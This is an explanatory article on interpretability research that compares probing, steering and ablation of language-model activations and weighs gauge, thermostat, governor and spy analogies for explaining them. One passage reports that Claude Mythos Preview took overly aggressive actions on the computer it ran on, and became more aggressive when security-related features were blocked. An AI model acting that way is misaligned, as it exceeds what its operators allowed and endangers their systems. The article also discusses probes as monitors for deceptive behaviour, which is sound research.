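# Analogies for explaining interpretability findings to non-specialists

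## What do researchers measure and change inside a model?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its text input and output. The work is mathematical, and researchers who explain it to journalists, officials or the public often use analogies such as a dashboard gauge, a brain scan, a microscope or a lie detector. Many of these analogies confuse finding that a piece of information can be read from inside a model with finding that changing this information would change the model's behaviour. To judge an analogy, a reader has to know which of a few possible operations the researchers performed.

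### Activations and directions

A language model is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, one set of numbers, the parameters, describes the connections inside the network, and training sets their values. The model's internal components produce a second set, the activations, only when the model processes a text, and these differ from one text to the next.

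The model processes text in layers. After each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The formulas below call this list h. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) studies three models with 32 to 48 layers, in which h contains several thousand numbers. We can picture h as a point. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and several thousand numbers fix a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Nobody can draw such a space, but distances and angles in it work much as they do on paper.

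In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave small models template sentences in which a reviewer either found a film incredible and enjoyed it, or found it horrible and hated it. Subtracting the average activations for the hostile sentences from the average for the favourable ones gives a direction in the space of activations, with favourable texts further along it one way and hostile texts further the other way. Researchers call this a representation of sentiment, meaning a pattern in the activations that varies with whether the text is favourable. Tigges and colleagues looked for the direction with five methods, which gave similar results. The cosine similarities between them ranged from 72.6% to 99.1%, where 100% means the same direction, while a random direction reached at most 2.4%.

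Some properties form curves rather than straight lines. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence on how far models store properties as directions. Its counterexamples include days of the week, which lie on a circle, and the numbers in two-digit sums, which lie on a spiral.

Researchers can also train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find features without first choosing a property to look for. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how this network rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them inactive for any one text, and rebuilds the original activations from that list. Each feature has its own direction, which researchers can read, add or remove like any other direction.

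### Reading, adding and removing

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, already counted probing among the prominent methods for analysing language models. The formula is

score = w·h + b

To compute the score, researchers multiply each number in h by its own weight, add up the products, and add a constant b. A positive score means "favourable" and a negative one means "hostile". Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b by training on labelled examples, which leaves the model unchanged. This is readout, which means recovering information from activations without changing them.

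A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which property researchers look for. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black versus white pieces were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for the player's own pieces versus the opponent's reached 99%. Researchers also need something to compare a high score with. The online note *Probes and Validity* describes a common baseline, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on labels assigned to words at random. If the probe learns the random labels too, it is probably flexible enough to memorise words, so its score on the real property is weaker evidence about the model.

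Steering alters the activations while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

Here v is a direction, α is a number that sets how far and which way to push, and h' is the altered state that the remaining layers use. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) derives v from two prompts, such as one that expresses love and one that expresses hate, by subtracting the second prompt's activations from the first's. When Tigges and colleagues started from an enthusiastic film review and pushed progressively further towards the negative end of the sentiment direction, the model's continuations became steadily more negative and stayed mostly coherent. Because a stronger push also has side effects, Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. Otherwise, a direction could seem more effective only because it disturbed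 the model more.

Ablation takes a direction away. If v has length 1, the amount of h that lies along v is v·h, and the operation subtracts exactly that much:

h' = h − (v·h)v

The result has no component along v, so favourable and hostile texts no longer differ in that direction. Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction this way in a model that was classifying film reviews, and the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Chance is 50% with two possible answers, so a model that was 90% correct would fall to about 60%. Removing the direction only at commas produced a 36% loss, which suggests that the model collects information about sentiment at punctuation marks and uses it later.

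Those models were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports a similar result for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy on a sentiment test fell by 37.2 percentage points when researchers ablated a direction that runs from unpleasant to pleasant. Ablating random directions in the same way lowered accuracy by no more than 0.88 points in any of the three models tested, so damage alone does not explain the result. An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because other components can take over the work of the part that researchers switched off. Quanta Magazine describes cases of this "self-repair".

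### A model with two numbers

Researchers could read sentiment from a direction in these models, and that direction also affected the output. An example small enough to work by hand shows why a direction can be readable without affecting the output.

Suppose a model's whole internal state is two numbers, which are (3,3) when some concept is present in the text and (1,1) when it is absent. The model outputs the second number. A researcher who does not know this trains a probe on the first number and gets the score "first number minus 2". The probe predicts the output perfectly on every text, because the output is 3 whenever the score is positive and 1 whenever it is negative.

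Now the researcher takes a text without the concept and edits the state.

| State | Where it comes from | Probe score | Probe's label | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | text with the concept | +1 | present | 3 |
| (1,1) | text without the concept | −1 | absent | 1 |
| (3,1) | 2 added to the first number of (1,1) | +1 | present | 1 |
| (1,3) | 2 added to the second number of (1,1) | −1 | absent | 3 |

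Adding 2 to the first number flips the probe's reading but leaves the output at 1. Adding 2 to the second number changes the output to 3 but leaves the probe's reading at "absent". Ablation also shows that only the second number affects the output. When the first number is set to zero, the output is still 3 or 1, depending on the text. When the second number is set to zero, the output is 0 for every text.

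The two numbers rise and fall together in every text, so a probe on the second number would have scored exactly as well, and more texts could not have shown the researcher which number the output depends on. The edits show this because they create states, (3,1) and (1,3), that no text produces. For the same reason, edits in real models call for some caution. Tigges and colleagues say they are wary of steering because it can take activations outside their usual range.

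The same reasoning works for a state of any length, as long as the output is linear. Let the output be y = u·h + c, where u holds the model's own weights and c is a constant. Put the steered state into the formula:

u·(h + αv) + c = y + α(u·v)

Steering along v shifts the output by α(u·v) and the probe's score by α(w·v). When v is perpendicular to u, the output does not change, whatever the value of α. In the two-number model, w is (1,0) and u is (0,1), so steering along (1,0) shifts the score by α and leaves the output unchanged. Ablating v shifts the output by −(v·h)(u·v), which is also zero when v is perpendicular to u. Improving the probe changes w but not u, which is part of the model.

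Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a similar example, a network with three internal numbers whose output always equals its input. The first number is an exact copy of the input, but it has a weight of zero in the output. A probe could recover the input from that number without error, yet changing the number wouldn't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction "causally disconnected" and point out that real models have room for many of them. In one type of layer in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, 3,072 internal numbers pass through a linear step that outputs only 768. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, or three-quarters of the space, therefore have no effect on what the layer passes on, even though they can hold information that a probe could read.

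### Why it takes an experiment

Real networks are not linear from end to end, so researchers can't check the angle against a single fixed u. For a small push, the formula still holds approximately if u stands for the output's sensitivity at the current state, which changes with the text. Shafran and Geva (2026) measured this sensitivity in four language models in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. Most of it lay in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, or 0.7 to 1.2% of the available dimensions, and those directions varied with the context. Small changes to the state in most directions therefore hardly affect the output.

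Their results also give reason not to treat the two-number model as typical. The output was 37.6% more sensitive along directions found by trained probes than along random ones, so a direction that is good for reading a concept is more likely than average to matter to the output, though it may not. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for reading truthfulness or sentiment is not the best one for steering it, and *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) separates variables that can be read from those the model uses, in small models that process strings of brackets. On the other side, Park and colleagues showed mathematically in 2024 that a single account can cover both reading and steering a concept, given a suitable way of measuring angles. But Lee and colleagues point out that this analysis covers only a model's last layer. For the layers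 in between, researchers have to make the edit and see what the model does.

### "This can be read" and "this drives behaviour"

Researchers make two kinds of claim about a quantity inside a model, that it is readable and that it is causal. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) calls a quantity readable if a linear probe recovers it better than chance, and causal if an edit along the probe's direction changes the model's answer more than matched comparison edits do. Interpretability researchers also speak of causal use, meaning that the model's own later computation reads the representation and acts on it. "Control" should mean causing a change in the model's behaviour, which a probe score alone does not show. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, therefore recommends using probes to generate hypotheses about causes,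 which other experiments must then confirm.

The claim that matters depends on the decision being made. For monitoring, the first claim can be enough. Sharkey and colleagues observe that it may be hard to tell features that merely recognise deceptive behaviour from mechanisms that produce it, but that a method that flags both would still help to catch those mechanisms. The operator of such a monitor needs to know whether the correlation holds on texts unlike those used in training, because with thousands of dimensions available, a probe can easily pick up an accidental correlation.

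A developer may propose to a regulator that it make a model safe by suppressing a feature. That plan works only if the feature affects the behaviour in the direction the developer expects. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example in its summary of the document Anthropic published about its model Claude Mythos Preview. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active while the model was taking overly aggressive actions on the computer it ran on, so an onlooker could have thought they caused those actions. When Anthropic's researchers blocked the features, the model became more aggressive. The blog's interpretation is that the features had been part of the computation that restrained the model.

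A headline announcing that researchers have located honesty inside a model could refer to a team that can detect dishonest answers or to one that can prevent them. Someone deciding how far to trust the model cannot tell which the researchers have shown unless the report describes what they changed and what the model then did.

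## How does the comparison with gauges and controls work?

Most people will learn about these experiments through analogies, not formulas, so it matters what an analogy leads them to believe about the model. In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) argued that an analogy carries over the relations between things but not their attributes. One of her examples compares a battery to a reservoir, because both store energy and release it to power something else. They differ in size, shape, colour and material, but those differences don't weaken the analogy.

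An attribute describes one object ("the sun is yellow"), while a relation links two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). Relations can belong to a larger system, often a causal one, and according to Gentner's theory, people making an analogy are more likely to carry over relations from such a system than isolated ones. Her main example is Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. The sun is more massive and hotter than the planets, but people carry only the first relation over to the nucleus and its electrons. Mass belongs to the same system as force and motion, because if a planet outweighed the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet. Temperature is not part of that system. When two things share attributes but no relations, as a sunflower and the sun do, Gentner calls the match "mere appearance", and it explains very little.

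Readers also tend to assume that a fact about the familiar system has a counterpart in the new one, even when none is known. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, calls these assumptions candidate inferences, cites experiments in which people drew them, and warns that they are not guaranteed to be correct. To judge a comparison between a model and a familiar device, we can list the parts that correspond, find a relation that does not carry over, and work out what a reader would wrongly infer from it. The most important relation here is causal, meaning which part changes which.

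### Dashboards, knobs and levers in research papers

Interpretability researchers themselves use the language of instruments and controls. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built TalkTuner, a panel beside a chatbot that displays the model's internal estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They compare the panel's imprecision to that of early fuel gauges in cars, which fluctuated wildly as the car moved but still showed whether there was any fuel. Sharkey and colleagues describe the idea of a dashboard for "the internal features that influence a chatbot's answers". The word "influence" makes a causal claim that the gauge comparison doesn't cover, since a fuel gauge can work well without affecting the engine.

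Other papers borrow terms from controls. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether a readable direction was a "causal lever" for a model's risk-taking, and found that pushing along it did not reliably shift the model's choices. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) examines when the direction that detects a behaviour is also a "control knob" for it.

On Chen and colleagues' panel, the same bar serves as display and control. For instance, one bar shows how confident the model is that the user is male, and clicking an arrow beside it sets that confidence to 100%, after which the chatbot answers again. The display and the control use separately trained sets of probes. The researchers trained the reading probes on activations at the end of an added sentence, "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, or another attribute), and the control probes on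 activations at the end of the user's own message. They then shifted the model's activations by the same amount along the directions from each set, on 30 questions per attribute, and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers had changed to suit the attribute.

| Attribute | Reading accuracy, reading probes | Reading accuracy, control probes | Successful edits, reading probes | Successful edits, control probes |
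|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

For all four attributes, the probes that were more accurate for reading were less effective for editing. The gaps are modest, the sample of 30 questions is small, and both kinds of direction worked fairly well for both purposes. Still, a user who sees one bar cannot tell that the number on it and the arrow beside it depend on different directions.

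The word "dashboard" is ambiguous, since a car's dashboard has both gauges and controls. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) uses clearer terms, sorting interfaces by whether people can "inspect" the model's activations or "steer" them. Of the three interfaces it lists for everyday users, TalkTuner allows both, and the other two allow only inspection.

### The speedometer and the accelerator

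A car is a convenient illustration because most people know that the speedometer shows its speed and the accelerator changes it, but the comparison works only if it includes the driver.

| In the car | In the model |
|---|---|
| The car's speed at this moment | A property of the text, such as whether a review is favourable |
| The speedometer needle | The representation of that property |
| A passenger who reads the needle | A probe |
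| The driver, who may or may not look at the needle | The later layers |
| Bending the needle | Steering |
| Covering the dial | Ablation |
| The accelerator | A direction to which the output is sensitive |
| What the car does next | The model's output |

Suppose someone bends the speedometer needle so that it reads 10 km/h too low. A driver who watches the needle to keep to a limit of 50 km/h will accelerate until it points to 50, and the car will be going at 60. If the driver instead uses a cruise control that relies on a sensor on the wheels, the bent needle doesn't affect the car's speed, because neither the driver nor the cruise control uses it.

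Before anyone bends it, the needle is equally accurate in both cars. A passenger could record its position every minute for a year and still not know whether the driver ever looked at it. Similarly, the researcher who probed the two-number model could not tell from the probe whether the model used the representation. Just as the needle affects the driving only if the driver looks at it, a representation affects a model's behaviour only if later layers use it.

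The first car also shows that an edit can work in an unexpected direction. Lowering the needle made the car go faster because the driver was using the needle to limit the speed. The features that researchers blocked in Claude Mythos Preview may have restrained the model in a similar way.

The sentiment direction was both a gauge and a lever, so shortening the comparison to "a gauge, not a lever" would misdescribe it. The phrase would also overstate what a probe shows when nobody has edited the representation. Training a probe doesn't test whether the model uses the representation, so it can't show that the representation is idle. Adding a driver to the comparison leaves open whether anyone reads the needle, and bending the needle to see whether the driving changes is one way to find out.

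*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) describes a case close to the second car. In Gemma, an open model from Google, adding a direction found by readout left the model's betting flat across six strengths. Adding a direction built from the betting behaviour itself raised the bets, with an effect about 4.4 standard deviations above that of random directions. The paper concludes that the first direction "reports the state, while the behaviour-built direction moves the bet".

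### The thermometer and the thermostat

Holding a thermometer in a warm hand raises its reading but doesn't change the room's temperature. A thermostat also contains a thermometer, but it uses the reading to control the heating. *When does a control system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple digital thermostat in which a sensor measures the room's temperature, and the device switches the heater on if the temperature is below the chosen setting and off if it is too high. Holding this sensor in a warm hand turns the heating off, so the room gets colder.

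A thermometer and a thermostat can have identical sensors, but only the thermostat uses the reading to control the heating. Calling a representation "a thermometer rather than a thermostat" is therefore a claim about how it connects to the rest of the model. More measurements of the representation's accuracy cannot support that claim.

In an older type of thermostat, a single metal coil both senses the temperature and switches on the heater. The coil is made of two metals that expand by different amounts when they warm up, so it bends as the temperature changes. When the room cools to the chosen setting, the free end of the coil touches a contact and turns on the heater.

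### The Watt governor

James Watt's governor, a device that kept steam engines at a steady speed, does the same thing without electricity. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (Hutson, 2021) explains how the engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two metal balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. An onlooker could read the engine's speed from the angle of the arms and slow the engine by lifting them.

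Philosophers have argued for decades over whether the angle of the arms represents the speed. Tim van Gelder said in 1995 that it does not, in part because a correlation alone doesn't make one thing a representation of another. William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does more than correlate with the speed, because the valve uses it as an indicator of the speed. Hutson agrees with Bechtel and says a representation requires something represented, something that represents it, and a user. Horsman and colleagues also side against van Gelder. Interpretability researchers use "representation" more loosely and do not require a user, so Bechtel's sense is closer to what they call causal use.

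The same part of a model can therefore serve as an instrument, a control, both, or neither. In the language models tested in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, the direction that steered the format of an answer was also a nearly perfect detector of that format. For hallucination, the direction that steered the model towards refusing to answer scored only about 0.7 as a detector, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A separate detection direction scored 1.000.

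A control can also work without a working gauge, like the accelerator in a car whose speedometer is stuck at zero. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a particular task, such as giving a word's opposite. These often worked even when the logit lens, which applies the model's own final output step to its earlier activations, did not reveal the correct answer at any layer. The researchers tried a more flexible probe on ten of these cases. It recovered the answer in five, and none of their methods recovered it in the other five.

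The gambling experiments partly fit the comparison with a governor. Gemma bet more when the researchers removed the direction that tracked how much money it had left, so that part of its state had been limiting its bets, as a governor's arms limit an engine's speed. But pushing a governor's arms further out would close the valve further, whereas adding to this direction had no more effect than adding a random one, so one successful edit doesn't show that a part will work as a control both when it is removed and when it is increased.

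### Causes that correlations miss

Thermostats and governors are feedback systems, and feedback can make a real cause invisible to anyone who only observes. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a very simple controller, which we can think of as a thermostat. Let P be the room's temperature measured from the chosen setting, O the heating and D the effect of the weather. Two equations describe the system:

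P = O + D

dO/dt = −kP

In the first equation, the heating and the weather together determine the temperature. In the second, the heating increases while the room is too cold and decreases while it is too warm, at a rate set by k. Kennaway let D vary at random and measured the correlations.

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and room temperature | Yes | 0.002 |
| Weather and room temperature | Yes | 0.043 |
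| Weather and heating | No, only through the room temperature | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 in these simulations as indistinguishable from zero. An observer who relied on the correlations would conclude that the heating is unrelated to the room's temperature and that the weather controls the heater directly.

This happens because the controller keeps the temperature nearly steady. The temperature varied about 23 times less than the disturbance did, so the heating had to cancel the effect of the weather almost exactly. The second equation also explains why heating and temperature are not correlated, because it makes P proportional to the rate at which O changes, not to the size of O. The product of O and its rate of change is the rate of change of O²/2. If O stays within limits, so does O²/2, and its average rate of change over a long period is close to zero. The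 positive and negative contributions to the correlation therefore cancel out.

Kennaway's simulations involve no language models, so they are not evidence of how common such loops are inside one. They do show that neither a weak correlation nor a strong one settles whether one variable causes another. Even an intervention can mislead. Opening a window in a house with a good thermostat hardly changes the indoor temperature, because the heater works harder to compensate. Self-repair in a model can similarly hide the effect of an ablation.

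### Where the comparison breaks

Each of these devices has a causal relation that need not exist in a model.

| Comparison | What does not carry over | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Speedometer and accelerator | Both concern the same quantity, the car's speed. A representation can track a fact about the user, while an edit changes the answer. | Changing a representation changes the fact it tracks. |
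| Thermometer and thermostat | A thermostat compares its reading with a chosen setting. A representation may have no such target. | The model is trying to keep the property at some level. |
| Watt governor | We can see the linkage between the arms and the valve. In a model, researchers have to find the connection by experiment. | Looking at a representation is enough to show what it affects. |

Chen and colleagues give an example of the first mismatch. Their chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When they set its internal estimate of the user to low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights, although neither the user nor the timetable had changed.

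All three comparisons also share some weaknesses. The first is that a manufacturer installs a speedometer for the driver to read, whereas researchers build a probe for their own use and don't feed its score back to the model. Because the representation is part of the model but the probe is not, the probe corresponds to a passenger in the car rather than to the needle. A reader who equates the probe with the needle may think that a more accurate probe gives more influence over the model, when it only reads the representation more accurately.

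Gauges in a car are also separate from one another, while representations overlap. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) points out that when a model stores several features in shared directions, adding to one inevitably disturbs the others. In that paper's experiments on medical tasks, only about 12% of the signal the researchers were trying to use was specific to the failure they wanted to correct, and the other 88% was shared with the model's work on the task itself. It is as if the needles were tied together, so that bending the speedometer's needle also moved the fuel gauge's. The word "dial" leaves out this and other side effects of steering.

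Finally, nobody designed these dials. The label on a direction is inferred from examples, whereas an engineer labels a speedometer after connecting it to the wheels. *DimSteer* (2026) presents a writing tool that automatically finds stylistic directions and offers them to writers as sliders, and it describes them as "interface hypotheses rather than precise semantic knobs". Participants in its user study generally thought the labels were descriptive but were less sure that a slider changed only what its label named. Thirteen of the 16 opened a view that compared the text before and after a change, and nine kept it open the whole time they were using sliders. They had good reason to check, because a direction labelled "formal" could also change a text's length or emotional tone.

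### A foreign government and a mind-reader

Some analogies don't involve gauges. Aryaman Arora, an interpretability researcher, asks readers to imagine a Hittite spy inside the government of a neighbouring kingdom. The spy can falsify any report the government receives and can see every decision it makes, but the officials write to each other in a code no one can break. The spy wants to know which officials are responsible for which decisions.

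Training a program to predict decisions from the coded messages corresponds to probing. Even if the program predicts very well, the spy can't learn from it who is in charge, because accurate predictions show only that a message could have informed a decision, not that it did. To find that out, the spy has to interfere. Erasing messages corresponds to ablation, though it may only cause confusion in the offices. A better method is to replace an urgent message with a routine "all clear". If no help then goes to a flooded town, the spy has found part of the process that handles disasters. The spy can also give false information to only some of the officials and see whether the decision changes.

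Unlike the speedometer, this analogy has a large number of unlabeled parts, many of which both receive information and pass it on. It also explains why researchers care what they substitute for the activations they remove. Its main weakness is that officials have intentions and know what their messages mean. A reader could easily conclude that some component of the model understands the plan or is in charge, and nothing in the experiments implies either. The analogy also takes several paragraphs to set up, so it suits a long article better than a headline.

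In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke raises a different worry, that a sufficiently powerful probe can work out a concept from raw material in the activations even if the model has no such concept. He compares this to a mind-reader studying his brain as he looks at German, which he can't read well enough to pick out the verbs. A mind-reader who knew German could combine his reactions to various groups of letters to find a pattern that occurs whenever he sees a German verb. The pattern would be reliable, but the knowledge of what a German verb looks like would come from the mind-reader. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) asks whether the probe has "just learned the task".

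The speedometer comparison leaves this problem out, because nobody doubts that the needle shows the speed. Goedecke notes that researchers deal with it by limiting what their probes can do, and by strengthening or weakening the pattern to see how the model responds. Limiting the probe is not enough by itself. The probe in the two-number model was far too simple to have supplied the concept, yet it read a number that the model did not use. A reader who knows only the mind-reader story might conclude that if a very simple probe succeeds, the model must be using the information. The comparison with the car whose driver never looks at the needle is a better correction for that mistake.

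## Can a model hold information that does not drive its behaviour?

Some signals in language models are like a speedometer that no driver looks at. Researchers can read them from the activations almost perfectly, but changing them hardly affects what the model writes. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "predict/control discrepancy", from Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), to describe this mismatch between the features that predict a behaviour and those that steer it.

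At least three things can cause such a discrepancy. One is that the probe has learned the task itself, like the mind-reader who knew German. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check for this, using the random labels described earlier. *Steerable but Not Decodable* avoids this problem by reading activations with the logit lens, which has no parameters to train.

Another cause is that the signal tracks something that usually accompanies the property. If the false statements in a training set happen to be longer than the true ones, a probe for falsehood could measure length instead, and pushing along its direction might make the model wordier without making it less truthful. Researchers can check for this with examples that separate the two, such as short falsehoods. Bhalla and colleagues tried to make four models mention simple topics such as coffee, chess or snow. Directions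 taken from probes did worse than the logit lens, and the researchers think the probes had probably learned similar spurious correlations.

Finally, the representation may be exactly what the researchers think it is, even though the later layers don't use it. Only editing the activations can reveal this. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 with amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and measures how much worse the model then does at its task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that how well a probe performs need not correlate with how important the information is to the task.

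Later work on this kind of test, which Tiwari and colleagues also cite, adds two requirements. The removal has to be complete, because a model that can still use what is left will seem not to depend on the information. It also has to be selective, because removing unrelated information can damage the model and make it seem to depend on something it doesn't use.

### Paper losses and realized losses

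Walsh and Barkett read one signal in a model, correlated it with the model's choices, and altered it. They were studying the realization effect in gambling. A loss is a "paper" loss while the bet or investment is still open, and a realized loss once the account is closed. In experiments, people took more risk after a paper loss, apparently in the hope of breaking even, and less after a realized one.

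The researchers described such situations to 25 language models and asked each for its next wager, between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs, and a risk level from 1 to 5. The models' answers depended on the description, but not in the way people's do. For example, the models wagered more after realized losses, whereas people wager less.

Walsh and Barkett then looked inside one of the models, Gemma 3 4B. They averaged its activations over 756 descriptions of realized outcomes and 756 matching descriptions of paper outcomes, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. In 91% of another 756 pairs, the realized version lay further along this direction than the paper version. For 28 pairs written by a different model, the figure was 93%. The signal was weaker in prompts that asked for a wager or an investment choice. In those, the realized version lay further along in 81% of 324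 pairs, and the average gap between the two versions was a third as large.

The signal did not significantly predict the wagers once Walsh and Barkett controlled for other differences between the prompts, such as their subject, the amount of money, whether it was a gain or a loss, and which model had written them. Without these controls, an increase of one standard deviation along the direction went with a wager 84.44 francs higher. With them, the difference was 5.21 francs, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.776). The controls hardly changed the link with the risk level, which went from 0.136 to 0.134 points, but this link was already weak and fell just short of significance with the controls.

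One of the controls, "pair role", seems to record whether a prompt was the paper or the realized version. If so, the regression had already removed the main difference that the direction encodes, and the 5 francs show only whether an unusually strong signal goes with an unusually large wager. A comparison within pairs has a similar limit. Pairs with a larger gap along the direction showed almost no tendency to have a larger gap in wagers (a correlation of 0.072). Neither analysis could establish whether the signal affects the wager, so the researchers also had to change the signal directly.

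The researchers added the direction to the model's activations at the last token in layer 18 while it answered 648 prompts. Positive values point towards "realized" and negative values towards "paper".

| Push | Average change in wager (francs) | Average change in risk level | Median change in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 | 0 |
| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 | 0 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 | 0 |
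| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 | 0 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 | 0 |

The average wager rose slightly whichever way the researchers pushed along the direction, and the median change was zero every time. If the direction controlled betting, opposite pushes should have moved the wagers in opposite directions.

The results by risk level are slightly less clear-cut than the paper's summary of them. The averages fall steadily down the table, from positive to negative, which is roughly what a weak control would produce. But the whole range is less than a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, and Walsh and Barkett report no confidence intervals, so the trend could easily be noise. About a quarter of the prompts are also missing from each row, partly because steering disrupted the format of the answers.

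### What a failed push can show

Either Gemma does not use this direction when it chooses a wager, or the push was too weak or in the wrong place to show that it does. Researchers try to tell these explanations apart with a positive control, a test that should succeed if the method works at all.

For their positive control, Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each scenario "realized" or "paper". A push of 100 towards "realized" raised the share of "realized" labels from 14.0% to 19.8%, and the opposite push lowered it to 12.0%. Both changes have the right sign but are small, and the model's accuracy stayed between 51% and 52%, close to guessing. The control also used a slightly different direction, computed from all the pairs, and some of its prompts contained the instructions twice by mistake. Since the push barely changed the model's answers even when the question was about what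 the direction encodes, its failure to change wagers is weak evidence that the model ignores the signal when betting.

Walsh and Barkett reply that if the problem were that the push was too weak, a negative push should at least have reversed the effect. This doesn't seem to follow, because a push too weak to matter leaves only noise, which we wouldn't expect to reverse when the push does.

A better reply might be that the push was not weak. In the prompts about wagers and investments, the realized and paper versions lay 137 units apart on average. If the pushes are in the same units, which Walsh and Barkett do not state, a push of 150 was slightly larger than that gap. It still acted on one token at one layer, and they limit the null result to this set-up.

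They also never removed the direction, only added it. In the gambling experiments described earlier, only removing the direction that tracked Gemma's remaining money showed that the model used it.

*Lagged Coupling* tested many more pushes, using six sizes of Pythia (open models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters) at eight stages of training each. In every size, a probe could read the target information almost perfectly from the earliest stage onwards. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, pushing along the probe's direction had no clear effect beyond that of random pushes of the same size. Of the other five pushes, four moved the answer the wrong way, all very early in training, and one helped. With 48 tests, we would expect about two to cross the paper's threshold by chance.

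The paper answers the objection that the pushes were too weak by pointing out that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested. This is stronger evidence than the lack of a reversal, but the measurements were coarse in the larger models. The largest effect of a probe push anywhere in the study was 0.016 on the paper's answer score, while typical random pushes shifted the score by about 0.029 in the model with 6.9 billion parameters and 0.033 in the one with 12 billion. So the experiment could have missed an effect in those two models as large as any it found elsewhere.

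At the first stage, the 12-billion-parameter model's own output distinguished right from wrong answers hardly better than chance (0.524, where 0.5 is guessing), while the probe scored at least 0.990. This early probe score calls for some caution, because the probe may have been detecting the wording of the prompts, which is present in the activations whether or not the model has learned the task.

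A null result is stronger evidence when the same push, at the same place and strength, changes something it should change, and when the measurement is precise enough to rule out an effect big enough to matter. Even then, the result applies only to the direction the researchers pushed, and the model may use the same information along another direction.

### Many ways to detect an invented country

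*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* found several such directions for one piece of information. The researchers asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small open model, 50 questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups perfectly, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions in the first group.

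The researchers then built two directions for detecting invented things and one for refusing to answer.

- The activation detector is the difference between the model's average activations for invented and for real things.
- The word detector comes from the model's output weights, the numbers that turn its final activations into a choice of word. It points towards cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and away from confident ones such as "Paris".
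- The refusal direction also comes from the output weights. It points towards words such as "No" and "cannot" and away from words such as "Yes".

Both detectors separated invented from real things almost perfectly, yet they were nearly perpendicular to each other, with a cosine of 0.11. The word detector had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction, an angle of about 83 degrees, and the activation detector had a cosine of −0.06 with it. Unrelated directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so 0.12 is more than chance but far from 1, the cosine of identical directions.

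In a purely linear model, a push of length α along the word detector's direction would move the activations only 0.12α along the refusal direction. The push would have to be about eight times as strong to move them as far towards refusal as a direct push would.

A direction with a small cosine can still affect behaviour. Pushing along the word detector cut the share of invented answers from about 70% to 40%, and the model did not wrongly refuse any of the 50 real questions. Pushing along the activation detector made the model invent more answers. The paper states in places that the detecting direction makes fabrication worse, but this is true only of the activation detector. The word detector's success is less surprising given that it was made from the first words of cautious answers, so it is already partly a direction for giving them.

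Mixing the two kinds of direction worked better. The researchers rotated the word detector by 15 degrees towards refusal and tested it on new questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible inventions such as the Treaty of Valmora. The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions.

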